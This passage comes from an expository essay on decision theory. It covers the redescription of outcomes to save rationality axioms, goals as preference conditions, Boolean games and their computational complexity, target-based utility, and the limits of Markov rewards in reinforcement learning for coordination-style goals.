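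Mamou finds the test incomplete. He reads Dreier as asking whether Maurice would prefer staying at home, when the alternative was Rome, to going mountaineering. Nobody can face this choice, because if mountaineering were available, the alternative to home would no longer be Rome. Mamou also imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. Going to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. For her, the outcome to divide is "going to Rome", so asking about two ways of staying at home would not reveal her reason. One could ask about every possible division, but then people would have to examine a great many imaginary choices before they could count as rational.

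In Mamou's view, decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already contains everything that matters to the agent. The consistency axioms apply to preferences described in this way, and a separate theory would have to explain which descriptions are correct. The philosopher Philip Pettit had argued earlier, along similar lines, that decision theory cannot determine on its own when two outcomes are the same. He would have settled this using the properties that people desire, as they appear in everyday explanations of behaviour.

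Baccelli and Mongin compare these proposals and prefer to ask which differences the agent cares about. They accept Dreier's point that a person who could have had a respectable reason for a choice may have made it for a different reason. But they think the menu makes the reason clear enough in simple cases, such as the tea and cocaine example.

Judge 3 passes this test by definition, since she cares only about having voted for the winner. Whether the diner passes depends on why he orders the second most expensive wine. If he wants to avoid looking either stingy or extravagant, he cares about a wine's rank by price, and the redescription captures his motive. If he is only following a habit, the same utility function fits his orders but represents a desire he doesn't have.

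### Whether redescription saves the axioms

Baccelli and Mongin doubt that rules about which differences may count solve the main problem. They think redescriptions often change some outcomes but ignore others to which the same reasoning applies, and are often isolated from existing work in decision theory. They also object that redescriptions often save an axiom only trivially. Once the cake is redescribed, for instance, the contraction property holds only because it no longer has a shorter menu to apply to. They would prefer a redescription that made the axiom imply the puzzling choice.

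They propose developing each redescription into a full theory and examining the result. For the cake, they use a theory by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura in which a norm removes some options from each menu before the person chooses. One can restate the contraction property for the options that remain. The norm permits the medium piece when all three pieces are available, but not when the large piece is gone. The restated property therefore doesn't apply to the medium piece, so the axiom is still only trivially satisfied, even though the theory is complete and well connected to the rest of the field.

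Redescription does worse with the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The amounts are in millions of francs. The first choice is between 100 for certain and a lottery that pays 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of 100 and a 10 per cent chance of 500. Allais considered it reasonable to take the certain 100 in the first choice and the chance of 500 in the second. But under expected utility, someone who takes the certain 100 must have

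$$0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and this is also the condition for preferring the 11 per cent chance of 100 in the second choice.

The usual redescription distinguishes "nothing, with regret" from "nothing, without regret". A person who got nothing would feel regret if they had given up a certain 100, but not if they would probably have got nothing anyway. Baccelli and Mongin test this with an urn of 100 numbered balls. In the standard theories of regret, a person compares what they got with what the other option would have paid on the same ball. These comparisons are identical in the two choices, so the theories don't produce Allais's pattern.

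A theory of disappointment does produce it, because the person compares what they got with what their own lottery paid on average. Getting nothing is 139 below the average in the first choice but only 50 below it in the second, so it can be much worse in the first. However, the theory violates the axiom the redescription was supposed to protect, the sure-thing principle, according to which outcomes that two options have in common shouldn't affect the choice between them.

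Baccelli and Mongin find redescription most successful for Daniel Ellsberg's paradox, which concerns bets on draws from an urn whose mix of colours is partly unknown. But the solution describes the uncertainty more finely, rather than the outcomes, and it replaces expected utility with a modified formula. They conclude that one eventually has to choose between defending an axiom and defending the choices that violate it.

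Other philosophers are more favourable to redescription. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, note that Richard Bradley's 2017 book on decision theory largely endorses it. Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the expected-utility rule and restrict the utility function instead. He reports that Mongin and Baccelli consider this "utterly unpractical" for regret, and concedes that they may be right. He suggests that for some purposes it may be more convenient to define utility over material goods only and revise the rule.

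### How much each description excludes

According to the psychologist Amos Tversky, whom Baccelli and Mongin quote, without any constraints "the consequences can always be interpreted so as to satisfy the axioms", which leaves the theory empty. The same objection applies to selection functions. If we put no restrictions on them, they can assign any set of moves to any context, so at least one will fit whatever a person does.

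With two contestants, we can count how much each description excludes. There are four contexts, and in each a judge can accept A only, B only, or both. This gives 3⁴ = 81 selection functions that always accept something.

Utility functions over the winner can represent only three of these, one each for a judge who prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent. Utility functions over the vote and the winner can represent 51. Each context compares two of the four pairs of a vote and a winner, and the four comparisons form a ring. A utility function exists unless there is at least one strict preference and all the strict preferences point in the same direction around the ring. This rules out 15 cases for each direction, or 30 of the 81. Utility functions over the whole context can represent all 81.

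One of the 30 excluded judges votes for A whenever the result is already settled and for B whenever her vote makes a difference. Each pair below gives her vote first and the winner second. She prefers (A, A) to (B, A) when A is sure to win, and (A, B) to (B, B) when B is sure to win. When the contestant she votes for would win, she prefers (B, B) to (A, A). When the contestant she votes against would win, she prefers (B, A) to (A, B). Her preferences therefore form a cycle from (A, A) to (B, A) to (A, B) to (B, B) and back to (A, A).

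The last of these contexts never arises under majority rule. The other three comparisons don't form a ring, so utility functions over the vote and the winner can represent all 27 possible patterns. An economist who observed the judges only under majority rule could never find one whose votes contradicted the redescribed theory, so Tversky's charge is correct in that setting. But if the same utility function also has to represent how a judge votes under minority rule, some patterns of voting will refute the theory.

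A particular selection function can be refuted too. If A is sure to win and judge 3 willingly votes for B, the fixed-point function is wrong about her, and so is the utility function that assigns 1 when her vote matches the winner. The two functions give the same predictions in every context, so neither is more open to the charge of being empty.

With finitely many moves and outcomes, whole numbers are enough for a utility function, and Judge 3's uses only 0 and 1. Selection functions therefore have no advantage in this case from avoiding real numbers, some of which take infinitely many digits to write down.

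A better argument is that one can discover someone's selection function by watching what they choose in different situations, whereas a payoff combines facts about the situation with facts about the person. This is a good reason not to start from a payoff table, but it doesn't count against judge 3's utility function, since the outcome rule describes the contest and *u* describes only her. The argument is stronger against a utility function over whole contexts. If someone's choices follow no simpler pattern, an analyst may be able to write such a function only by finding out which moves the person accepts in each context and assigning 1 to those moves, which requires already having the selection function.

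## Goals as conditions to be met

Judge 3's goal is a condition that each outcome either meets or fails, as long as the outcome records her vote as well as the winner. We can describe what she wants by stating this condition, without translating it into numbers. Early researchers in artificial intelligence usually did this, and gave their planning programs lists of goals rather than utility functions.

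Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, point out that a goal only divides outcomes into those that meet it and those that don't. It therefore gives no reason to choose between two plans that both achieve it, and no guidance when no plan does. They propose defining goals in terms of a preference relation.

### Other things equal

The simplest definition gives an agent a utility of 1 if the goal is achieved and 0 if it isn't. Wellman and Doyle's counterexample is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. It might get them quickly or slowly, get many or few, or slip on a peel along the way. Many outcomes with bananas are worse for the monkey than many outcomes without, but the 0-or-1 function ranks every outcome with bananas above every outcome without them.

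Their own definition divides the description of an outcome into two parts. One part is whether a condition γ holds, and the other, *w*, is everything else the agent cares about. (For goals about sequences of events, the outcome has to be a whole history.) Writing ≿ for "at least as good as", γ is a goal if

$$(\gamma, w) \succsim (\text{not } \gamma, w) \quad \text{for every } w$$

that can occur both with γ and without it. It is a strict goal if the preference is strict for at least one *w*.

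The wife in Battle of the Sexes has two strict goals in this sense. She prefers being with her husband to being apart from him, both at the ballet (3 against 1) and at the football match (2 against 0). She also prefers the ballet to football, both with him (3 against 2) and alone (1 against 0).

Without the words "other things equal", she couldn't have both goals. "Be together" would rank every outcome with her husband above every outcome without him, so football together would be better than the ballet alone. "Be at the ballet" would rank those two outcomes in the opposite order.

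Even with those words, the two goals conflict when her husband is at the football match. Wellman and Doyle use a list of goals to rank outcomes. One outcome is at least as good as another if it meets every goal the other meets and everything outside the list is the same. For the wife, going to the ballet together ranks first and going to football alone ranks last. Going to football together and going to the ballet alone each meet one goal that the other fails, so the rule does not rank them against each other.

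This gap is different from the incomplete preferences discussed earlier. The wife definitely prefers football together (2) to the ballet alone (1), but one can't infer this from her goals. If the ballet alone were worth 2.5 to her, she would have the same two goals and the opposite preference. To settle such cases, one needs to know how strong each goal is and how the goals interact.

Some planning researchers had supplied this information by giving each goal a fixed number of points. Two points for being together and one for the ballet reproduce the wife's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If her payoff for going to the ballet alone were 2.5 instead of 1, no such assignment would fit, because the ballet would be worth 2.5 more than football when she is alone but only 1 more when she has company. Wellman and Doyle think that assigning fixed points to goals implies much more about an agent's preferences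 than people normally mean when they state a goal.

### Voting for A is not a goal

Whether a condition counts as a goal can depend on how we divide up the outcomes. In Wellman and Doyle's example, someone prefers wearing a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not wearing one otherwise. Neither "I am wearing a raincoat" nor its opposite is a goal, because each is worse in some circumstances. But if the description allowed comparisons only between rainy outcomes, wearing a raincoat would be a goal.

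Similarly, Judge 3 prefers to have voted for A if A wins and for B if B wins, so neither vote is a goal when "everything else" means who wins. Wellman and Doyle solve this by including the qualification in the condition. "My vote matches the winner" is a goal, because she prefers a match whoever wins.

The parts of a goal need not be goals themselves. For one of the strangers in New York, "we are both at Grand Central" is a goal if we hold the other stranger's location fixed, but "I am at Grand Central" is not, because it is worse than the alternative when the other stranger is at the Empire State Building. A planning program that split the joint goal into separate tasks could therefore send the stranger to the wrong place.

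### Boolean games

In a Boolean game, each player's goal is a logical formula about what all the players do. Ianovski (2017), in *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games*, traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Harrenstein, van der Hoek, Meyer and Witteveen. They considered two players with opposite goals and built each game as a tree of yes-or-no decisions. Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and colleagues, in *Boolean games revisited*, dropped the tree and extended the definition to any number of players with any goals.

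Their games consist of variables that can be true or false. Each variable belongs to one player, who chooses its value, and each player has a formula as a goal. A player's payoff is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose player 1 controls *p*, player 2 controls *q*, and both have the goal *p* ↔ *q*, which means "*p* if and only if *q*". The payoff table is:

| | Player 2: *q* true | Player 2: *q* false |
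|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: *p* true** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: *p* false** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *p* and *q* stand for "stranger 1 goes to Grand Central" and "stranger 2 goes to Grand Central", this is the New York game, with the same three equilibria.

Bonzon and colleagues show how to find the pure equilibria by logic alone. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when, for each player, either the player's goal is true or the other players' choices have made it impossible. In this game, each player can always make *p* ↔ *q* true by matching the other's variable, so neither player's choice can make the goal impossible. A profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly when *p* ↔ *q* is true, that is, when both variables are true or both are false. If player 2 wanted the variables to differ, as in matching pennies, there would be no equilibrium, because *p* ↔ *q* would have to be both true and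 false.

The method also works for the original voting contest. Let *a*, *b* and *c* mean that judges 1, 2 and 3 respectively vote for A. A judge is in the majority if at least one other judge votes the same way, so judge 3's goal is

$$(c \leftrightarrow a) \lor (c \leftrightarrow b).$$

She can always achieve this, and so can judge 2, whose goal has the same form. Both goals are true exactly when *b* ↔ *c* is true. When it is, judge 1 either gets the winner he wants or can't change the result, so the equilibria are the four profiles in which judges 2 and 3 agree, as before.

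An outcome in a Boolean game lists everyone's choices, and judge 3 already had a utility function on such outcomes. The formula adds no new preferences, but it can be much shorter than a payoff table.

### The size of the description

Suppose *n* players each control one variable and all want the variables to have the same value. Their shared goal is

$$(p_1 \land \dots \land p_n) \lor (\neg p_1 \land \dots \land \neg p_n),$$

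which mentions 2*n* variables, counting repeats. Even if we write it out separately for every player, the total is only 2*n*². A payoff table needs *n* numbers for each of the 2ⁿ profiles:

| Players | Numbers in the payoff table | Variables mentioned in all the goals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 24 | 18 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 200 |
| 20 | 20,971,520 | 800 |

Formulas can also be much shorter than the original game trees. Ianovski considers two players who control *k* variables each, where player 1 wants each of his variables to match the corresponding one of player 2's. The formula grows in proportion to *k*, but the tree needs at least 2ᵏ endpoints, because player 1 wins in 2ᵏ profiles and each must lead to a different endpoint. If two of them led to the same endpoint, combining player 1's choices from one with player 2's choices from the other would also lead there, but player 1 loses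 with that combination.

A goal has a short formula only if it has a simple pattern. With 20 variables there are over a million possible profiles, and a goal can include or exclude each one independently. There are far more such goals than short formulas, so most goals need formulas hundreds of thousands of symbols long.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

A short description can also make the game harder to analyse. Bonzon and colleagues prove that deciding whether a Boolean game has a pure equilibrium is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, even with only two players who have opposite goals. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice works against every reply, and "complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class. The problem is hard because one has to search a huge number of profiles for a candidate, and then check that no player has a better way to set their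 variables. A player with 20 variables can set them in over a million ways.

Restricting the form of the goals makes the problem easier. If each goal is a list of alternatives, each specifying the values of some variables, the problem is NP-complete. A computer can then check a proposed equilibrium quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. The formula for *n* coordinating players has this form. Some two-player games are easier still, including those in which each goal is a set of requirements that must all hold and that involve at most two variables each. A computer can solve these games in polynomial time, meaning the work grows only as a fixed power of the game's size. One can write *p* ↔ *q* in this form, as "*p* or not *q*" and "*q* or not *p*".

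Ianovski also describes a weaker kind of equilibrium due to Dunne and Wooldridge, in which no player can gain by changing at most *k* of their own variables. For a small fixed *k*, each player has relatively few changes to consider. The limit makes no difference in the coordination game, where each player controls only one variable.

If players can randomise, an equilibrium always exists, so Ianovski asks instead whether some equilibrium gives each player at least a given payoff. He proves that this problem is NEXP-complete for two players. NEXP contains problems whose solutions may take exponentially long even to check. One reason for the difficulty is that a randomised strategy for a player with *k* variables may need a separate probability for each of the 2ᵏ settings of those variables.

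These results concern the hardest games that formulas can describe, but in the coordination game, the two equilibria that give everyone what they want are obvious.

### Costs and taxes

Michael Wooldridge and co-authors have studied whether an outsider could steer the players towards a particular equilibrium. In the version Ianovski describes, setting a variable to true has a cost, and a planner can add a tax. Players want to keep their costs down, but their goals take absolute priority. Deciding whether some tax scheme can bring about a condition the planner wants is again Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

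In the *p* ↔ *q* game, a tax on true makes false the cheaper choice for both players. But the tax doesn't eliminate the equilibrium in which both choose true, because a player who switched alone would fail to match the other, and no tax saving makes up for that. Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge call an equilibrium hard if taxes and payments between players cannot eliminate it. Both pure equilibria of this game are hard, so a tax could at most give the players a reason to expect one rather than the other.

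Kraus and Wooldridge consider a planner who decides which player controls which variable. Giving one player both *p* and *q* would solve the coordination problem, because that player could match them without guessing what anyone else will do.

### Maximising the chance of reaching a target

Formulas and goals are fixed conditions, but an agent may not know exactly what counts as success. Suppose someone is organising a boat trip for 20 friends, and the boat will sail only if enough of them turn up. She doesn't know the minimum, but gives these probabilities to four possibilities:

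| Minimum number, *t* | Probability that it is *t* | Probability that it is *t* or less |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1 |

She can choose a date on which 18 people are certain to come, or one on which all 20 will come with probability 0.7 and only 10 otherwise. The trip has a chance of 0.8 on the first date and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 on the second, so she should choose the first. If she knew that the boat needed all 20, the trip would have no chance on the first date and a chance of 0.7 on the second.

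The calculation for the second date is an expected utility, with the last column of the table as the utility function. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, show that this works in general. Let *X* be the uncertain result of an action and *T* an uncertain target, and suppose that *X* and *T* are independent, so that learning one tells the agent nothing about the other. Define *u*(*x*) = *P*(*T* ≤ *x*). Then

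$$P(X \ge T) = \sum_x P(X = x)\,P(T \le x) = \sum_x P(X = x)\,u(x).$$

The left side is the probability of reaching the target, and the right side is the expected value of *u*. An agent who maximises one therefore maximises the other.

For the converse, start with someone who maximises expected utility and whose utility function is bounded and never falls as the result improves. Shifting and rescaling the function doesn't affect any choice, so we can let it run from 0 to 1. If the possible results are *x*₁ < *x*₂ < … < *x*ₙ, let the target be *x*ₖ with probability *u*(*x*ₖ) − *u*(*x*ₖ₋₁) for each *k* from 2 to *n*. These probabilities add up to 1, and the chance that *x*ₖ reaches the target is *u*(*x*ₖ). For example, suppose that attendances of 10, 15, 18 and 20 have utilities of 0, 5, 9 and 10. Dividing by 10 gives a target of 15 with probability 0.5, 18 with probability 0.4 and 20 with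 probability 0.1. (If the results form a continuous range, *u* must also be continuous from the right.)

In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) prove the same equivalence from the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, in which probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. They note that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are already probabilities of a kind. For example, selfish Sarah's utility for the equal split is the probability of taking everything at which she finds the gamble exactly as good as the split. For each utility, the target theory adds an event with that probability. For the utility of 18 people, the event is that 18 are enough.

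An ordinary 0-or-1 utility function corresponds to a target the agent knows for certain. Uncertainty about the target produces the values in between and also gives a new explanation of risk aversion. If low targets are more likely than high ones, each improvement adds less to the chance of success than the one before, so the agent prefers a sure result to a gamble with the same average.

### When the target interpretation fails

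The independence condition matters. Suppose good and bad weather are equally likely. In good weather the boat needs 18 people and 18 friends come, while in bad weather it needs 10 and 12 come, so the trip is certain to go ahead. If a coin toss unrelated to the weather instead determined whether 12 or 18 came, the trip would fail whenever 12 came in good weather, which happens a quarter of the time. Attendance has the same probabilities in both cases, so no expected utility of attendance could distinguish them.

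Bordley and LiCalzi suggest using a separate target for each state of the world, here one for good weather and one for bad. The utility function *u* then depends on the weather as well as on attendance. LiCalzi (2009) similarly uses context-dependence to explain the Allais paradox without assuming that people distort probabilities.

Another limit is that some utility functions over several attributes have no target interpretation, as *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows. The coordination game illustrates the problem with setting a separate target for each player's variable. If true is 1 and false is 0, both targets must be 0 or less, because (0, 0) is a complete success. But then (1, 0) also meets both targets, even though the players failed to coordinate. We can avoid this by using a single attribute, "the choices match", just as judge 3 needed the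 condition "my vote matches the winner".

### Eighteen people out of twenty

The three approaches treat partial success differently. Suppose the organiser's only goal, in Wellman and Doyle's sense, is that all 20 friends come. The goal is unmet whether 18 come or 10, so it gives no reason to prefer 18. She could instead have 20 goals, one for each friend's presence. Having 18 friends come is then better than having only 17 of the same 18. But if Ann and Bob are missing from one trip and only Carol from another, the goals don't rank the two, because the smaller group includes Carol and the larger one doesn't.

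If the organiser also doesn't care which friends are missing, the ranking depends only on how many people come, and more is better. This still only puts the possible turnouts in order, so it doesn't determine whether 18 people for certain is better than a 70 per cent chance of 20 and a 30 per cent chance of 10.

More seriously, all-or-nothing goals can give a Boolean game equilibria in which everyone fails. Suppose 20 people each choose between two meeting places, and each wants all 20 to choose the same one. If they split 18 to 2, everyone fails, and nobody can fix this by moving alone. By Bonzon and colleagues' test, the split is an equilibrium. So is every other split except 19 to 1, where the odd one out could join the rest. The game therefore has 1,048,536 pure equilibria, and everyone fails in all but the two where all 20 choose the same place.

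Allowing groups to move together removes the bad equilibria. Ianovski describes work on the core, which contains the profiles that no group of players can change in a way that benefits all its members. In the 18–2 split, the two people in the minority could move together and give everyone what they want. Only the two unanimous profiles are in the core. But this assumes people can agree on a joint move, which the strangers in New York could not do.

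Changing the goals also removes the bad equilibria, without any joint moves:

| What each of the 20 people wants | Payoffs in an 18–2 split | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 in the same place | 0 for everyone | Unanimous profiles and all splits except 19–1 |
| To be with more than half the group | 1 for the 18, 0 for the two | Unanimous profiles only |
| A point for each other person in the same place | 17 for the 18, 1 for the two | Unanimous profiles only |

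With the last goal, a person in the minority gets 1 and could get 18 by switching. Bonzon and colleagues regard the restriction to payoffs of 0 and 1 as a strong limitation, and suggest weighted goals as one extension. *Weighted Boolean formula games* (Mavronicolas, Monien and Wagner, 2015) studies games of this kind, in which a player has several formulas and the payoff is a weighted sum of their values. Here each person has 19 formulas, one for each possible match, so the description stays short.

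The target approach also gives partial success a value, such as the organiser's utility of 0.8 for 18 people. Her utility function is a weighted sum too. She gets 0.2 if at least 10 people come, another 0.3 if at least 15 come, another 0.3 if at least 18 come and the last 0.2 if all 20 come. Similarly, any utility function that never falls as attendance rises is equivalent to a weighted list of all-or-nothing goals, apart from the choice of scale. The weights let her compare a sure 18 with a gamble on 20, which she could not do with unweighted goals.

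Bordley and LiCalzi also apply targets to groups. A group might accept a decision only if it meets every member's target, or only if it meets some number of them. Suppose a proposed date suits each of the 20 friends independently with probability 0.9. The chance that it suits all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, while the chance that it suits at least 18 is about 68 per cent. A group that requires a date to suit everyone may therefore reject one that a group willing to accept 18 would choose.

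For the boat, *T* is a real minimum that the organiser could find out by calling the operator. If the friends were meeting for dinner instead, she might enjoy the evening more with each extra guest, with no particular number making it a success. One could still construct a target that fits her choices, but the 0.8 for 18 guests would measure how good the dinner was rather than the chance of any event. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer several interpretations of the target, including an unknown minimum and a standard of what is fair to expect, but admit that none seems completely convincing.

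## Goals that depend on a sequence of choices

Most of the goals so far concern a single choice by each player. An agent who acts many times may also want those choices to fit one another. Suppose a driver uses two empty private roads on alternate days. He wants to drive on the same side of both, but he doesn't mind which side. This is a coordination goal with only one player, who has to match his own earlier choices.

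Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn by trial and error, usually describes goals by rewards, which are numbers that the agent receives at each step. The agent tries to make the total reward as large as possible. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, a claim known as the reward hypothesis.

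### States, policies and rewards

In the standard model, at each step the environment is in some state and the agent chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and a deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action (or on the transition to the next state).

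The value of a policy π is its expected total reward from the starting state,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

The driver has two states, road 1 and road 2, which alternate whatever he does. He starts on road 1 and keeps left (L) or right (R) each day. His four deterministic policies are LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter gives his side on road 1 and the second his side on road 2. LL and RR satisfy his goal.

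### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate what a designer wants an agent to do from the rewards that convey it. They consider three ways of specifying a task:

- A set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if the acceptable policies are all optimal and every other policy is worse. In a weaker version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
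- An order on policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- An order on trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. This can express a task such as reaching a goal safely in under thirty steps, or else reaching a subgoal in under twenty.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories. For each kind, the paper proves that some task in some environment has no Markov reward that expresses it. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any of the four directions is acceptable.

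A single deterministic policy is easier to convey, at least if other policies may tie with it, because there is always a Markov reward that makes it optimal, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. For example, a reward of 1 for keeping left and 0 for keeping right makes "always keep left" optimal. The difficulty begins when the goal is to keep always to the same side, but either side will do.

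### The same side on both roads

Write *R*₁ and *R*₂ for the rewards on the two roads. A driver who takes side *a* on road 1 and side *b* on road 2 gets

$$V(a,b) = R_1(a) + \gamma R_2(b) + \gamma^2 R_1(a) + \dots = \frac{R_1(a) + \gamma R_2(b)}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

The value is a sum of two terms, one for each road. Therefore

$$V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL),$$

because both sides of the equation contain the same four rewards. If LL and RR were each better than both mixed policies, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward expresses the driver's goal, even in the weaker version.

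The goal is inexpressible even if the roads don't alternate, as long as there are two states that the agent is sure to visit under every policy. An optimal policy must choose a best action in every state it visits, since otherwise the agent could do better by changing that action. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, then left and right are both best actions in each of the two states, so the mixed policies are optimal too.

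The example of the strangers in New York follows the same pattern. We can't assign points to each stranger's location separately so that the total is 1 when they meet and 0 when they don't.

The driver's four policies form 15 non-empty sets. For nine of these, Markov rewards can make exactly the policies in the set optimal. Each of the nine allows one side or both on each road, and the sides allowed on one road do not depend on the side chosen on the other. Under the weaker version, Markov rewards can also express the four sets of three policies. The remaining two sets, "the same side on both roads" and "different sides on the two roads", cannot be expressed under either version.

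### A test for any task

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a Markov reward can express a given task in a given environment, and finds such a reward if there is one. For a set of acceptable policies, it works in three steps:

1. For each acceptable policy, and for each policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state, calculate how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted.
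2. Write each policy's value as a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. Require the acceptable policies to have equal values, and the others to be worse by at least a margin ε.
3. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, those rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

The requirements are all linear in the rewards, so the last step is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. For the driver they are

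$$V(LL) = V(RR), \quad V(LR) + \varepsilon \le V(LL), \quad V(RL) + \varepsilon \le V(LL).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives *V*(LR) + *V*(RL) + 2ε ≤ 2*V*(LL). But 2*V*(LL) = *V*(LL) + *V*(RR) = *V*(LR) + *V*(RL), so ε can't be positive and the algorithm correctly reports failure. The method needs rewards that can be any real number. If they had to come from a finite list, the problem would be NP-hard.

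Abel and colleagues ran the test on 200 random sets of policies for each setting, in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function. The proportion of sets with a reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This fits the driver's case, since LL and RR differ on both roads.

A task can also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, as Abel and colleagues prove. Skalse and Abate find the same problem with what they call modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point. In any one environment, a designer can penalise the states that don't allow a return, but those states differ between environments. Hedges and colleagues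 complained that payoffs must be reworked for every game. The complaint is justified for modal tasks, but judge 3's utility function stayed the same when the rules changed.

### Remembering the last choice

A reward function can express the driver's goal if it can depend on what he did the day before. Suppose he gets 1 each day he drives on the same side as the previous day, and 0 otherwise, including on the first day. With γ = 0.9, "always left" and "always right" are each worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Under either mixed policy, he changes sides every day and gets 0.

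This reward isn't Markov if the state is only the road, but it is if the state also records his last action. Adding the action is redescription applied to states instead of outcomes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues report that Abel and co-authors resolved their own counterexample in 2022 by constructing a new state in this way.

A larger problem is that remembering past actions adds states. The driver now has five states instead of two: the first day, and each combination of a road and a previous side. The number of deterministic policies rises from 4 to 32. Remembering one action adds only a few states, but a goal that depends on the last ten choices between left and right needs a memory with 1,024 possible contents, and one that depends on the whole past may need a memory that never stops growing. A learner also has to experience all these situations,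 which is one reason Abel and colleagues restricted their study to Markov rewards.

A reward machine keeps the memory small by storing only the information needed to reward the goal. It has a finite list of internal states, a rule for moving between them as the agent acts, and a reward function for each move. The driver's machine needs only three internal states: "first day", "last kept left" and "last kept right". *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes an agent that has to complete three tasks in a fixed order in a simulated office, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10. A machine can assign these rewards correctly by tracking how many tasks the agent has finished, without storing the agent's route.

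### An axiom about time

Bowling and colleagues ask exactly which preferences make the reward hypothesis true. They start with preferences over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, its lottery over histories is always at least as good as the other's.

If these preferences satisfy the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function *u* on histories, and we can define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises *u*. The sum of rewards then equals the utility, so in this sense the hypothesis is trivially true. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let *t*·*A* be the lottery *A* with the step *t* added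 at the beginning of every history. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

for all lotteries *A* and *B*, where γ(*t*) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step *t*. An earlier step may shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse it.

The original axiom uses only preferences. When γ(*t*) = 1, it concerns an agent who will get one of two histories, decided by a fair coin toss. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent about which history is delayed by an extra step, even if one is much better than the other.

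Their theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward *r* and a discount γ(*t*) for each step with

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The discount may vary from step to step, unlike the fixed γ used by Abel and colleagues.

The driver satisfies the first four axioms, because a utility of 1 for keeping to one side and 0 for switching represents his goal under risk. But he violates the fifth. Let *A* be keeping left on road 2 and *B* keeping right. If he kept left on road 1, *A* is better than *B* by 1, and if he kept right, *B* is better than *A* by 1. The axiom therefore requires

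$$1 = \gamma(t_L)\,[u(A) - u(B)] \quad \text{and} \quad -1 = \gamma(t_R)\,[u(A) - u(B)],$$

where *t*_L and *t*_R are keeping left and right on road 1. The bracket would have to be positive in the first equation and negative in the second.

It would be odd to call the driver irrational for this, because he has definite preferences over complete histories and they follow expected utility. The fifth axiom is easier to defend as a requirement that the description of each step include everything that affects the value of later steps.

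Other coordination goals break the other axioms. Giving a meeting absolute priority over money violates continuity, and having no exchange rate between them violates completeness. A minimum standard can violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with an example of an agent who maximises one reward subject to a limit on another. Suppose someone wants as much money as possible, provided that the chance of meeting a friend is at least one half:

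| Plan | Chance of meeting | Expected money |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0.5 | 10 |
| *B* | 0 | 20 |
| *C* | 1 | 0 |
| *A* or *C* on a coin toss | 0.75 | 5 |
| *B* or *C* on a coin toss | 0.5 | 10 |

This person prefers *A* to *B* because *B* doesn't meet the standard. But mixing each plan equally with *C* reverses the preference, since both mixtures meet the standard and the one with *B* yields more.

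Abel and colleagues included a task that accepts one policy and rejects another, although the two differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reject this kind of counterexample because both policies produce the same histories, so their assumptions give no basis for preferring one to the other. The driver's case is more serious because his policies lead to visibly different behaviour.

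### One number or several

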